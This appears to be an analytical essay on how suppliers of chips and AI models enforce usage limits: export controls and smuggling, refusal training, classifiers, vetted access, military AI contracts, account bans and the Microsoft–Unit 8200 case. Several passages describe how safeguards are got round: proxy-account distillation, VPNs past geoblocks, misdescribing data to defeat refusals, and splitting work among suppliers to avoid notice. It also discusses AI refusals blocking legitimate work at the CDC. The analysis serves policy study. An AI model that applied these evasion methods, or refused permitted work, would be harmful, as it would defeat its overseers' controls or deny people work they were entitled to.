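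BIS imposed $108 million in civil penalties in 2025, up from $10 million in 2024. Cadence's penalty accounted for 88 per cent of the 2025 total. In February 2026 BIS imposed a larger penalty, $252 million, on Applied Materials for exporting chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List.

Such penalties make sellers more careful only if the chance of being caught is high enough. Suppose a seller earns a profit of $10 on every $100 of a suspicious sale and would pay $300 if caught, about the same ratio of penalty to sales as in the Cadence case. Refusing the sale makes financial sense only if the chance of being caught is above about 3 per cent. End-use checks cover less than 1 per cent of exports, although tips, seizures and informants add to that chance. Managers who approve a sale may worry more about prison than about fines, because the company cannot take that punishment for them.

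Slow enforcement also weakens deterrence. The Inspector General noted that BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case. BIS had closed only seven of the 290 Russia and Belarus cases it opened during the audit period. Cadence settled ten years after the university went on the Entity List, and by then the managers who benefited from a sale may have left.

The law is also meant to stop sellers from protecting themselves by staying ignorant. An exporter needs a licence if it knows, or has "reason to know", that a sale may lead to a violation, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Know your customer*. The bureau also tells firms not to "self-blind" by discouraging customers from giving them information. But under this standard, each question a seller asks may turn up a red flag that it then has to resolve, so a seller that asks only the usual questions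 may feel safer than one that investigates.

This matters most for sales within the United States, where the customer rather than the seller exports the goods. Lenovo told The Wire China that its sale to Hsu was a standard domestic one and that he had falsified his identity and paperwork. The court documents do not suggest that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked whether Lenovo should have done better due diligence. An order for thousands of chips from a little-known Houston company might have justified a visit to the data centre meant to receive them.

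Officials can also have mixed incentives. Some end-use checks fall to Commerce Department staff whose usual job is promoting American exports, and GAO found that they had no guidance on keeping the two roles apart.

### How much gets through

Nobody knows how many AI chips smugglers have taken to China. Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that the number for 2024 was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The 7,000 or so chips that Hsu agreed to buy would be about a twentieth of that median. The Super Micro case is much larger. Its $2.5 billion would buy about 110,000 chips at the $23,000 or so per chip that Hsu agreed to pay, but complete servers cost more, so the real number is probably lower.

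Uko (2026), in *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, reported that prosecutors had accused another executive of smuggling $300 million worth of servers through Malaysia and Singapore. Companies may also be able to get round the controls without sending chips to China. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), a CBS News investigation found that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had obtained advanced chips, and that some had leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia.

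Russia's weapons provide similar evidence about simpler electronics. *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), a report by the Royal United Services Institute in London, found at least 450 types of foreign-made component, most from American companies, in 27 Russian weapons and other military systems. Many were ordinary electronics that Russia could have bought legally before the invasion, so not every part is evidence of a failed control. But the trade continued after the rules tightened. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), by the Kyiv School of Economics and the Yermak-McFaul sanctions group, found that Russia's imports of goods important to the war were only 10 per cent lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the invasion.

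That figure measures the value of the goods, however, and Russia was paying more for them. Economists at the Bank of Finland found in 2025 that the prices of export-controlled goods China sold to Russia rose by 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for the same goods sold elsewhere. If prices had already risen substantially by 2023, the quantity reaching Russia must have fallen by much more than 10 per cent.

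Chip smugglers also face added costs and delays. In February 2025 agents in Atlanta detained one of Hsu's shipments, so he had to find another route through warehouses around New York. Agents later removed about $30 million worth of equipment from the New Jersey warehouse. The intended recipients thought an undercover agent had stolen it and paid him $1 million to get it back, but they lost both the money and the equipment. Nvidia says it does not repair or support restricted products, which makes smuggled chips less useful even if they arrive.

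Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes like Hsu's were unlikely to supply the hundred thousand or more chips needed for the most advanced AI development. But he thought research institutes or military users could make do with far fewer. Controls can therefore slow a large AI company while barely affecting a military laboratory that needs a few hundred chips. US senators who opposed selling H200 chips to China cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had said its biggest obstacle to competing with US companies was its lack of access to advanced American chips.

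The US government has also changed its position on what to restrict. On the day prosecutors announced Hsu's guilty plea in December 2025, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, including the model that made up much of Hsu's order. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis told CyberScoop that prosecutors still had to enforce the law as it stood at the time, and that a black market would leave the government unable to tell how buyers used the chips. Even so, a seller that expects a restriction to be lifted has less reason to invest in enforcing it.

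### Asking the chip where it is

Sellers could rely less on paperwork if they could verify where chips are. In one method, a server at a known location sends a message to a chip and measures how long the reply takes. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If each chip signs its reply with a secret key, a replica with a copied serial number cannot produce a valid reply.

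The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location verification for exported advanced chips and make exporters report signs of diversion. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location verification. The plan also called for stronger enforcement against the diversion of AI computing power, as the law firm Miller & Chevalier notes. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that customers could choose to install to estimate a chip's location from reply times.

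An optional location-checking tool will not catch smugglers who don't install it. A mandatory one could show that a chip had stopped responding, but officials would still have to find out whether the chip was in China, broken or disconnected for security. It would also not detect a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia, because the chips would be in their approved location.

### AI companies screen their own customers

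AI developers now do some of the same screening before giving customers access to their models. OpenAI began blocking access to its programming interface from China and other unsupported countries in July 2024. Blocking a country's internet addresses is easy, but users there can easily get around the block with a foreign address, so companies have added checks on ownership and identity. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies, wherever they operate, that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported countries such as China. BIS published a similar ownership rule for the Entity List at the end of that month, then in November suspended it for a year.

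Without ownership rules, a Chinese company could open an office in Singapore and sign up there. But the rules also exclude subsidiaries with no interest in weapons or surveillance, and the supplier has to find out who owns each customer. Since April 2025 OpenAI has required organisations to verify their identity with a government-issued document before using some of its advanced models. Each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder to open accounts in bulk.

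*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of how customers evade these checks. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The developers used commercial proxy services, which resell access, much as chip smugglers use shell companies. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers, and replaced accounts that Anthropic banned.

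These figures come from a company with a commercial interest in stopping its rivals from copying it, and they include only the accounts it found. They still show that screening at sign-up failed thousands of times. Opening a false account is much cheaper than buying a server through a shell company, and a customer who gets caught usually loses only the account. The supplier also has less power than BIS, which can seize goods and work with prosecutors.

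But Anthropic could see how the accounts behaved, whereas Lenovo could no longer see what happened to its chips once a courier had collected them. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic responded by tightening its checks on the types of account that the proxies had used most, including those for students, security researchers and start-ups.

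## Building the limit into the model or its hosting

A technical limit acts each time someone uses the product, so it can stop an approved customer who later turns to a forbidden use, which screening before supply cannot do. Suppliers build these limits in five main ways, which differ in what they can detect, who can change them and what legitimate work they block.

### Five kinds of technical limit

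Refusal training changes the model itself. The developer collects requests that the model should refuse, along with similar but harmless ones, and rewards the model for telling them apart. The model then tends to refuse anything that resembles the forbidden examples, including requests the developer never thought of. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for instance, declined to help prioritise drone strike targets, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Changing this behaviour permanently means retraining the model, which usually only the developer can do unless the model is open-weight. Training also makes models refuse some legitimate work, because a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may both ask how a virus spreads.

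A classifier runs separately from the model. It typically scores each request or answer and acts if the score passes a threshold. The operator can move the threshold without changing the model, so a classifier's mistakes are easier to correct than those of refusal training. A lower threshold catches more violations but also blocks more legitimate work. The operator can block a flagged request, save it for human review, or send it to a weaker model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 sent some requests to a weaker model when it came out in June 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported a backlash over a silent downgrade. A user who doesn't know about a downgrade may rely on a worse answer.

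A supplier can also reserve certain features, or a whole model, for customers it has vetted. Under Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, selected organisations could use its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. This limit depends on who the customer is, not on what the customer asks. The supplier can change the list of approved customers at any time. But the list shuts out legitimate users who have not passed the vetting, such as a small hospital that wants to test its own network, and it does not stop an approved customer from breaking the rules.

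Under cloud-only supply, the model stays on remote servers and customers reach it over a network. This rules out uses that need a local copy of the model. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher giving his personal views in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), points out that autonomous drones are attractive mainly because they can keep working when an enemy jams their signals, which requires a model on board. The limit also blocks legitimate work in places with poor connections, such as ships at sea.

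Whoever runs the servers can add or change classifiers or switch off the service. Supplying a model through the cloud therefore gives the developer control only if the developer runs the servers or the safeguards on them. For example, the Pentagon gets Claude Gov through cloud providers, but Anthropic does not control it there.

Finally, a supplier can limit where a product works. AI companies do this by blocking internet addresses, but these blocks are easy to get round. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes one researcher in an unsupported region who reached Claude through virtual servers in the United States. The blocks may also cut off honest customers who travel to such a region. Satellite internet companies can enforce location limits more reliably, because their networks need a terminal's location to connect it.

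### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink is a satellite internet service run by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Ukraine's army came to depend on it soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. SpaceX can turn the service on or off area by area.

In September 2022 Ukraine sent Starlink-controlled naval drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea, but they lost their connection on the way. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk originally said that Musk had ordered engineers to switch the service off. Isaacson later corrected this, saying that Starlink had not been active near Crimea and that Musk had refused an urgent request to activate it. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had also ordered a shutdown during a Ukrainian offensive in September 2022, in areas including part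 of the Kherson region, and that troops had lost communications. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

SpaceX stopped the naval attack more quickly than a contract clause could have, because it did not need Ukraine's cooperation, proof of a breach or a court order. But one executive's views on escalation determined what an army could do during a war, and the Pentagon fears the same from its own suppliers.

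Location limits worked less well against Russia. SpaceX did not offer Starlink there, but in early 2024 Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russian troops were using terminals in occupied parts of Ukraine. Cutting coverage along the front would also have disconnected Ukrainian troops a few kilometres away. In February 2026, after Russia had begun putting terminals on attack drones, SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry introduced a list of registered terminals and disconnected the rest. SpaceX also disconnected terminals that moved faster than a set speed.

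Ukrainian officials and Russian military bloggers reported that many Russian units lost their connections. Some Ukrainian soldiers with unregistered terminals also lost theirs. The list worked better than the location limit because whether a use was forbidden depended on who held the terminal, which could not be determined from its location. But registration can also be evaded. Ukrainian officials soon accused Russia of pressuring the families of prisoners of war to register terminals for its troops.

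### Three arrangements for classified work

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each agreed to supply models for classified work, but they have kept different amounts of technical control.

| | Anthropic (Claude Gov) | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the information | Court record | Company statements and redacted contract papers | Press reports |
| Safeguards outside the model | A tool that scores prompts for risk but cannot intervene | Classifiers that OpenAI says it runs and updates | Safety settings and filters |
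| Who can change them | Not Anthropic, once the model is in place | OpenAI, which says it has "full discretion" | Google, which must reportedly help change them on request |
| What the developer can see | Neither prompts nor risk scores | Enough to verify its limits, by its own account | Not public |

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: its training, safeguards that detect and sometimes block harmful activity in real time, and the usage policy. Claude Gov has only some of this protection, and its usage policy is purely contractual.

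Before each new version goes into use, the Pentagon and the cloud providers test it with prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests. The model, including any refusals Anthropic trained into it, then stays the same until a new one replaces it. Anthropic cannot see how well those refusals work, and it cannot correct them.

Anthropic's lack of access helped it in court. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, had warned that the company might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. The government later dropped that argument and focused on the risk of a sabotaged update. But the same lack of access means that Anthropic cannot interrupt a forbidden operation and may not know about it. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that when Bloomberg asked Amodei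 whether the military had used Claude in an American air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

OpenAI argues that its arrangement is safer because it keeps control of its safeguards, involves its own staff and does not supply models with their "guardrails off". It also says that other labs have weakened their technical safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies, which is a reasonable description of Claude Gov.

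Google has reportedly given its government customer more influence over the safeguards. Alex Turner of Google DeepMind, quoted in Fortune (2026), said the company "commits to modify safety filters at government request".

This duty has a legitimate purpose, because filters designed for the public would block a lot of ordinary military work. But if the Pentagon can have any filter loosened, the filters will stop careless or unauthorised users but won't prevent a use the Pentagon has approved. Google may not learn how its AI is used afterwards. eWeek reported that more than 600 employees signed a letter opposing the deal, partly because they feared the company could not monitor its AI in a classified environment.

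### Has anyone tested OpenAI's claim?

OpenAI says its setup lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits. It has not published results from the Pentagon work, and no outside test appears to be public. The safeguards were also unfinished when OpenAI announced the deal. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reports that Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's US national security policy, said a few days later that the terms "are still being negotiated". OpenAI and the Pentagon had allowed three months to settle open questions, including the technical safety mechanisms.

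Contract documents released since then have not settled the matter. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of them by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February has a section called "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, which might have one.

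The amendment supports OpenAI's statement that it would send engineers. They can work in places such as combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. They might notice a forbidden use, but the clause describes their job as helping government staff install and use the system, not auditing that use.

Another document defined OpenAI's national security models as having "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer told The Intercept, which is separately suing OpenAI over copyright, that the wording came from the signed contract, but later withdrew this. OpenAI says it rejected the wording, and the Pentagon says it is not in any active contract with the company. The corresponding passage in the February amendment is redacted. This draft is therefore evidence that the Pentagon wanted the wording, but not that OpenAI agreed to it.

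Cleared testers could test OpenAI's claim without revealing military secrets by sending mock forbidden tasks through ordinary Pentagon accounts, mixed with similar lawful tasks. OpenAI could then publish the share of forbidden tasks it detected, the share of lawful tasks it blocked by mistake, and how long it took to respond. Those figures would supply the detection and response rates in the earlier formula and part of the cost.

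OpenAI might also detect a use but lack the authority to stop it. Its Pentagon contract allows "all lawful purposes". In Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, Jessica Tillipman asks which term would prevail if the safeguards blocked something lawful. The answer isn't in the published excerpts. Transformer also doubts that OpenAI would refuse a Pentagon request to remove a safeguard, when the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for resisting.

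### What a request does not reveal

In a memo to his staff that leaked in March 2026, Amodei wrote that safeguards like OpenAI's were, in military use, "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". These numbers were a rough impression, and he was writing about a competitor that had just won the work his company had lost. His technical argument, as reported by The Decoder, deserves more attention: a model cannot detect whether a person will review its answer before a weapon fires, whether the data it analyses is about Americans or foreigners, or how the customer obtained that data.

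Suppose an analyst gives a model the transcripts of 200 intercepted phone calls and asks for a summary of who spoke to whom and what they planned. The calls could come from a lawful programme, in which a judge approved tapping one suspected spy's phone, or from an unlawful one, in which an agency recorded calls in bulk without a warrant. The request, transcripts and summary could be identical in both cases. The cases differ in whether there was a warrant, how the agency collected the calls and what it will do with the summary, but none of this has to appear in the text.

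The system could require the analyst to enter a warrant number. This would prevent some honest mistakes and leave a record for an auditor. But the customer would supply the number, and the model could not check it unless the system were connected to court records. The customer could also misdescribe the data, which Amodei wrote is often all it takes to get round a model's refusals. Safeguards can fail even when the text makes the forbidden purpose obvious. Transformer cites a 2025 report in which the UK's AI Security Institute found ways to bypass the safeguards of every system it tested.

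Barak accepts that missing context is a problem. He imagines the US tax agency replacing its staff with AI models, and its leaders then ordering audits of their political enemies. Each model might carry out its audit properly without any sign that the leaders had chosen the target for political reasons. A human employee reads the news and might realise that the audits were political, but a model starts each task without that knowledge.

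He is more optimistic about mass surveillance. He writes that no set of safeguards is perfect, but that it doesn't need to be perfect to prevent surveillance on a mass scale. The arithmetic supports him, since a classifier with even a 5 per cent chance of flagging each forbidden request has a 99 per cent chance of flagging at least one of 90. But if an agency describes all its data as foreign, the same false description may get every request past the classifier. The agency can also divide the work among several suppliers, so that none handles enough of it to notice.

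A supplier can learn more by examining many requests together. Common Dreams quotes an Anthropic report on biological misuse, which found that sophisticated users' exchanges could look "plausibly beneficial" one at a time but give clear warning signs in context. Surveillance could show a similar pattern, for example if an agency with a warrant for one suspect was summarising the calls of a million people. To notice this, a supplier needs records of use and staff who are allowed to read them. Anthropic has no such records for Claude Gov. OpenAI implies that it has them for its own service, because it could not verify its limits without them.

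Amodei later apologised for the tone of the memo and said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views", according to The American Bazaar. Barak wrote that it was too soon to know whether OpenAI's safeguards would be sufficient. The two may disagree more about how much risk is acceptable while nobody has measured the safeguards' performance than about how the safeguards work.

### Ten thousand false alarms a day

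A classifier can recognise nearly every forbidden request and still produce mostly false alarms, because forbidden requests are rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, of which 10 are forbidden. Its classifier catches 99 per cent of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. Each day it produces:

- 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 true alarms
- 9,999,990 × 0.001 = about 10,000 false alarms

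Only about one alarm in a thousand is genuine. If each takes five minutes to review, a day's alarms take more than 800 hours, a full day's work for over 100 people. On a classified network, every reviewer would need a security clearance.

A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If it confirms 95 per cent of the true alarms and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the false ones, reviewers are left with about 9 true alarms and 100 false ones. But it has to use different information, such as the account's history. If it examines the same text in the same way, it will probably repeat the first classifier's mistakes.

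The problem largely disappears if forbidden requests are common. If a surveillance programme sent 100,000 of the 10 million daily requests, the same classifier would produce 99,000 true alarms and 9,900 false ones, so ten in eleven alarms would be genuine. This supports Barak's view that mass surveillance is easier to detect than a rare misuse, provided that the classifier can tell the surveillance requests from lawful ones. If they look the same, it cannot catch 99 per cent of the surveillance requests without flagging the lawful ones too.

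The supplier could avoid reviewing alarms by automatically blocking every flagged request. Even if this blocked only one legitimate request in a thousand, the losses would fall mainly on people whose work resembles a forbidden use. Complaints would also give the supplier a one-sided picture, because users notice wrongful blocks but nobody sees the harm that correct ones prevent.

Claude's refusals at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025 are an example of this drawback. An email in the court record later described the problem as "almost resolved", but the government's lawyers repeatedly cited the incident against Anthropic. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no indication that the CDC suspected malice or negligence, or was dissatisfied with how Anthropic had resolved the matter.

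The refusals affected only some of the agency's prompts. A much broader interruption came in 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and the CDC's parent department announced it would disable Claude.

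## Detecting a violation and cutting off the customer: evidence from cloud and AI services

When no technical limit stops a forbidden use, the provider can still discover it afterwards and cut the customer off. Providers routinely do this to ordinary customers, and Anthropic alone closed more than 11 million accounts in the first half of 2026. They rarely cut off a state customer, and in the best-documented case, Microsoft acted only after a newspaper told it what to look for.

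### From a signal to a ban

A provider usually starts with a signal that something is wrong. Anthropic relies on its own detection systems, which include classifiers, and on reports from users, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Other companies also supply signals. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how a lead from the messaging service WhatsApp started an investigation into a network in Cambodia.

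Investigators then have to work out what the accounts are doing and which are connected. A request to translate a romantic message looks harmless by itself, but OpenAI found that users in the same network were also inventing investment experts, forging passports and legal notices, and posing as police officers to demand fines. Some kept records of employees' debts and wage deductions, which suggested that the people sending the messages might themselves be victims of trafficking. OpenAI could connect these activities because it could read the conversations.

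OpenAI banned the accounts, passed identifying details to other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the group to return. The scammers' messages suggested that they had contacted hundreds of people, but OpenAI could not tell how much money the victims had lost or whether the group carried on with another model.

Banned users can appeal, but only after they have lost the service. Anthropic's users appeal by logging in and filling out a form, according to the company's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*.

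### What the 2026 figures count

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), almost eight times the 1.45 million it reported in January for the previous six months. Misuse may not have risen nearly as much. Anthropic does not break the bans down by reason, and it closes accounts for signing up from an unsupported country as well as for repeated violations of its usage policy. A single person or service can also open thousands of accounts, as the proxy services that resold access to Claude did. More customers, more fake accounts or stricter detection could each explain much of the increase.

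Users filed 398,000 appeals in the same six months, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about a tenth of the appeals but less than 0.4 per cent of all bans. The true number of mistaken bans must be higher, because some wrongly banned users never appeal. If a tenth of all bans were mistaken, the total would be about 1.1 million. That is probably far too high, since innocent users have the most reason to appeal, but the published figures do not rule it out.

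Detection is easiest when the material itself is illegal. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. About 84 per cent came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. No similar list of fingerprints could identify mass surveillance, and a transcript alone may not reveal it either.

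OpenAI's threat reports count operations instead of accounts. The company disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Three reports between June and October 2026 described another five. OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six and measures how far their messages spread.

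| Operation, with date of report | Main use of ChatGPT | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| Two Chinese clusters, June | Posts and cartoons criticising US data centres, tariffs and technology policy | Category 1, with little or no response to most posts |
| Cambodian scam network, July | Fake profiles, forged documents and translated messages | Possibly hundreds of targets, with unknown losses |
| Russian front organisation in Latin America, October | Internal reports | Category 5, a first for an operation OpenAI had disrupted |
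| Iranian network, October | Planting articles under false names | Almost 100 published articles |

A ban may achieve little even when the operation is serious. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains that the Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with it. They ran a fake research centre whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) adds that much of what the centre published seemed to be the employees' own research. Losing ChatGPT would therefore probably have disrupted the operators' reporting to their superior more than the campaign itself.

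The Chinese clusters had less to lose, since hardly anyone responded to their posts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) also shows that such users can easily find substitutes. OpenAI does not allow access from China, but the operators hid their location with VPNs. They could also have run Chinese open-weight models, which OpenAI had earlier described as part of China's strategy for covert online operations, on their own computers. OpenAI did not know why they had chosen an American model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that some operators use different models at different stages of their work.

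A provider may also find the misuse too late. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers suspected of links to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment not to release it. One attacker used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In a separate breach, the hackers went from first access to bulk theft within hours. Anthropic disrupted the activity, but a provider cannot prevent a theft that quick if it needs even a day to investigate.

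The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic also stopped users who were building systems to identify and monitor dissidents, and that it banned the accounts in every case it described. Anthropic can therefore enforce a surveillance ban against customers whose prompts it can read. It chose these cases because they were notable and said they were not typical, so they don't show how often it catches such users, or catches them in time.

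### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft sold cloud services to Israel's Ministry of Defense for years before it found a violation. In late 2021 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, met Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency. *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reports that Sariel won Nadella's support for giving the unit a segregated area in Azure. The unit then built a system that collected and stored recordings of millions of mobile phone calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft told The Guardian that it had not known the unit was using its services to collect civilians' calls.

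After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Microsoft also gave the Israeli government emergency help to rescue hostages. It approved some requests and refused others, which gave staff a chance to consider the purpose of each. Customers do not have to ask Microsoft first for normal use of Azure.

Before the newspaper's investigation, the Associated Press had reported that the military used Azure to transcribe, translate and process intelligence from mass surveillance, as Fortune noted in May 2025. Microsoft published its first review that same month, but found no breach and no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

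On 6 August The Guardian published its joint investigation with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. The report named the unit and described what the unit was storing. Microsoft called these allegations "additional and precise" and on 15 August announced a new inquiry by the law firm Covington & Burling, with help from technical consultants.

By then the unit may already have moved the recordings. Sources told The Guardian that it took them out of the Netherlands within days of the article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

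Microsoft informed the ministry of its decision by letter in the third week of September 2025 (Abraham, 2025) and announced it publicly on 25 September. It disabled only specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released on 4 June 2026, adds that the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. Microsoft did not say how the ministry responded. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September 2025.

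Microsoft also announced five changes in June. It is strengthening the human rights checks it does before signing national security contracts, and will periodically review how its policies apply when a project or a conflict changes. It will also look at how it manages employees' security clearances in certain countries, give employees more guidance on forbidden uses, and provide more ways for them to report concerns. A new section of its reporting portal, called Trusted Technology Review, already accepts anonymous reports.

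Critics wanted more disclosure. In May, EFF had joined Amnesty International and three other groups in asking Microsoft to publish its findings. EFF also complained that the public had to guess whether the reported dismissal of Microsoft's general manager for Israel was connected to the investigation. The June summary did not mention staff departures or list the disabled services. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* pointed out that nobody had examined the contents of the military's data. The campaign group No Azure for Apartheid called the inquiry a whitewash (HG, 2026, *No Azure for Apartheid call out Microsoft ‘sham’ investigation*).

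### What the shut-off changed

Israeli military officials told Israeli news outlets that Unit 8200 had expected the decision and backed up the data, and that the shut-off had done no damage, according to the legal publication Lawfare. In its own summary, Microsoft mentions public reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. If these accounts are right, Microsoft stopped hosting the recordings but the unit kept them. The unit had seven weeks to prepare between the article and the announcement, and it had another supplier to turn to.

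A US court case suggests that the loss was larger than the officials claimed. Prosecutors accuse Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a Gazan who had moved to Louisiana, of taking part in the 7 October attack. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, collected 50 recordings of calls on two of his phone lines and gave six to the FBI. JNS's *US court records capture Gazan terrorist laughing during Oct. 7 massacre* (2026) reported in September that the court had released call transcripts.

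According to The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* (2026), a Shin Bet representative told the FBI in a document that Israeli authorities had been unable to open the original recordings since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the cloud services that held them. Al-Muhtadi has asked the court to stop the authentication of the six recordings. As of mid-October, The Yeshiva World knew of no ruling, and the American copies may still be usable.

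The document makes a complete backup seem unlikely. Unit 8200 may have missed some files, or its backup may not have included the Shin Bet's. It is also unclear whether these recordings came from the bulk collection. If so, supporters of the surveillance can cite the trial as an example of its value. Otherwise, Microsoft's shut-off also blocked material unrelated to the violation. Either way, the most specific loss on the public record is to a criminal prosecution, a legitimate use that a contractual limit can hinder.

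The AI services may have been harder to replace than the storage. An agency can copy recordings to another cloud in days or weeks, but it may need longer to rebuild the software that transcribes, translates and searches them. Nobody has published evidence of how long this took or whether Amazon received the data.

The ministry also kept its other Microsoft subscriptions. Amnesty International noted that the company still supplied products for security and military purposes. Microsoft can still withdraw these products if it finds another violation, but continuing to sell them made the first penalty small. There is no public evidence that the unit stopped recording Palestinians' calls.

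The strongest argument that the shut-off mattered is that it may deter some other customers from similar uses, now that they know Microsoft will switch off a defence ministry's services. But it could also lead them to keep backups or choose a supplier that cannot cut them off.

### Project Nimbus

Israel had already obtained terms of that kind from two other suppliers, Google and Amazon, according to The Guardian. The companies provide cloud services to the Israeli government under Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion that they won in 2021. In October 2025 The Guardian, again working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the contract forbids both companies from suspending or restricting the government's access, even if it breaches their terms of service, and exposes them to financial penalties if they do. The report drew on leaked Israeli finance ministry documents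 and people familiar with the negotiations.

Israeli officials reportedly feared that employees, shareholders or foreign courts would press the companies to withdraw. A government that runs essential services on a foreign company's servers has good reason to want a guarantee that they won't be cut off, and the Pentagon has made a similar argument about AI. But Israel's guarantee reportedly also covers uses that the supplier's policy forbids.

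Google has said that Israeli ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy, and that the work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks relevant to weapons or intelligence. After the October report, it repeated that nothing had changed and denied that it would evade its legal obligations. Amazon said it carefully reviews legal demands for customers' data and has no process for getting around its confidentiality duties. Israel's finance ministry said it was baseless to suggest that Israel makes companies break the law.

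These replies mostly addressed another reported term, under which the companies would secretly signal to Israel that they had given its data to a foreign court. Neither company published the clause on suspension. Google's statement and the leaked documents could both be accurate, because a ministry can agree to follow a policy under a contract that removes the usual penalty for breaking it. Under such a contract, Google or Amazon could detect a violation and complain about it, or decline to renew, but could not lawfully switch the service off. The chance of a timely response would be close to zero, however good their monitoring was.

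Nimbus also makes it easier to switch suppliers. The Guardian's sources said that Microsoft's bid for the contract suffered because the company refused some of Israel's demands. A customer that expects to break a supplier's rules can choose one that has given up the power to enforce them. But it is not publicly known whether Nimbus would have covered Unit 8200's recordings if the unit had moved them to Amazon.

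### Why the provider was the last to know

Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance conflicted with its promise not to look at customers' content. Its reviewers instead used business records, which show how much storage a customer uses, where that storage is, and which AI services the customer runs.

Those records can show that something unusual is happening without showing what it is. Suppose a unit stores a million phone calls an hour, the figure in The Guardian's headline. If a call lasts two minutes on average and needs 2 kilobytes a second, the recordings take up 240 gigabytes an hour, or about 2,100 terabytes a year. Microsoft would see that much storage in its billing records, but an archive of security video or medical scans could look much the same.

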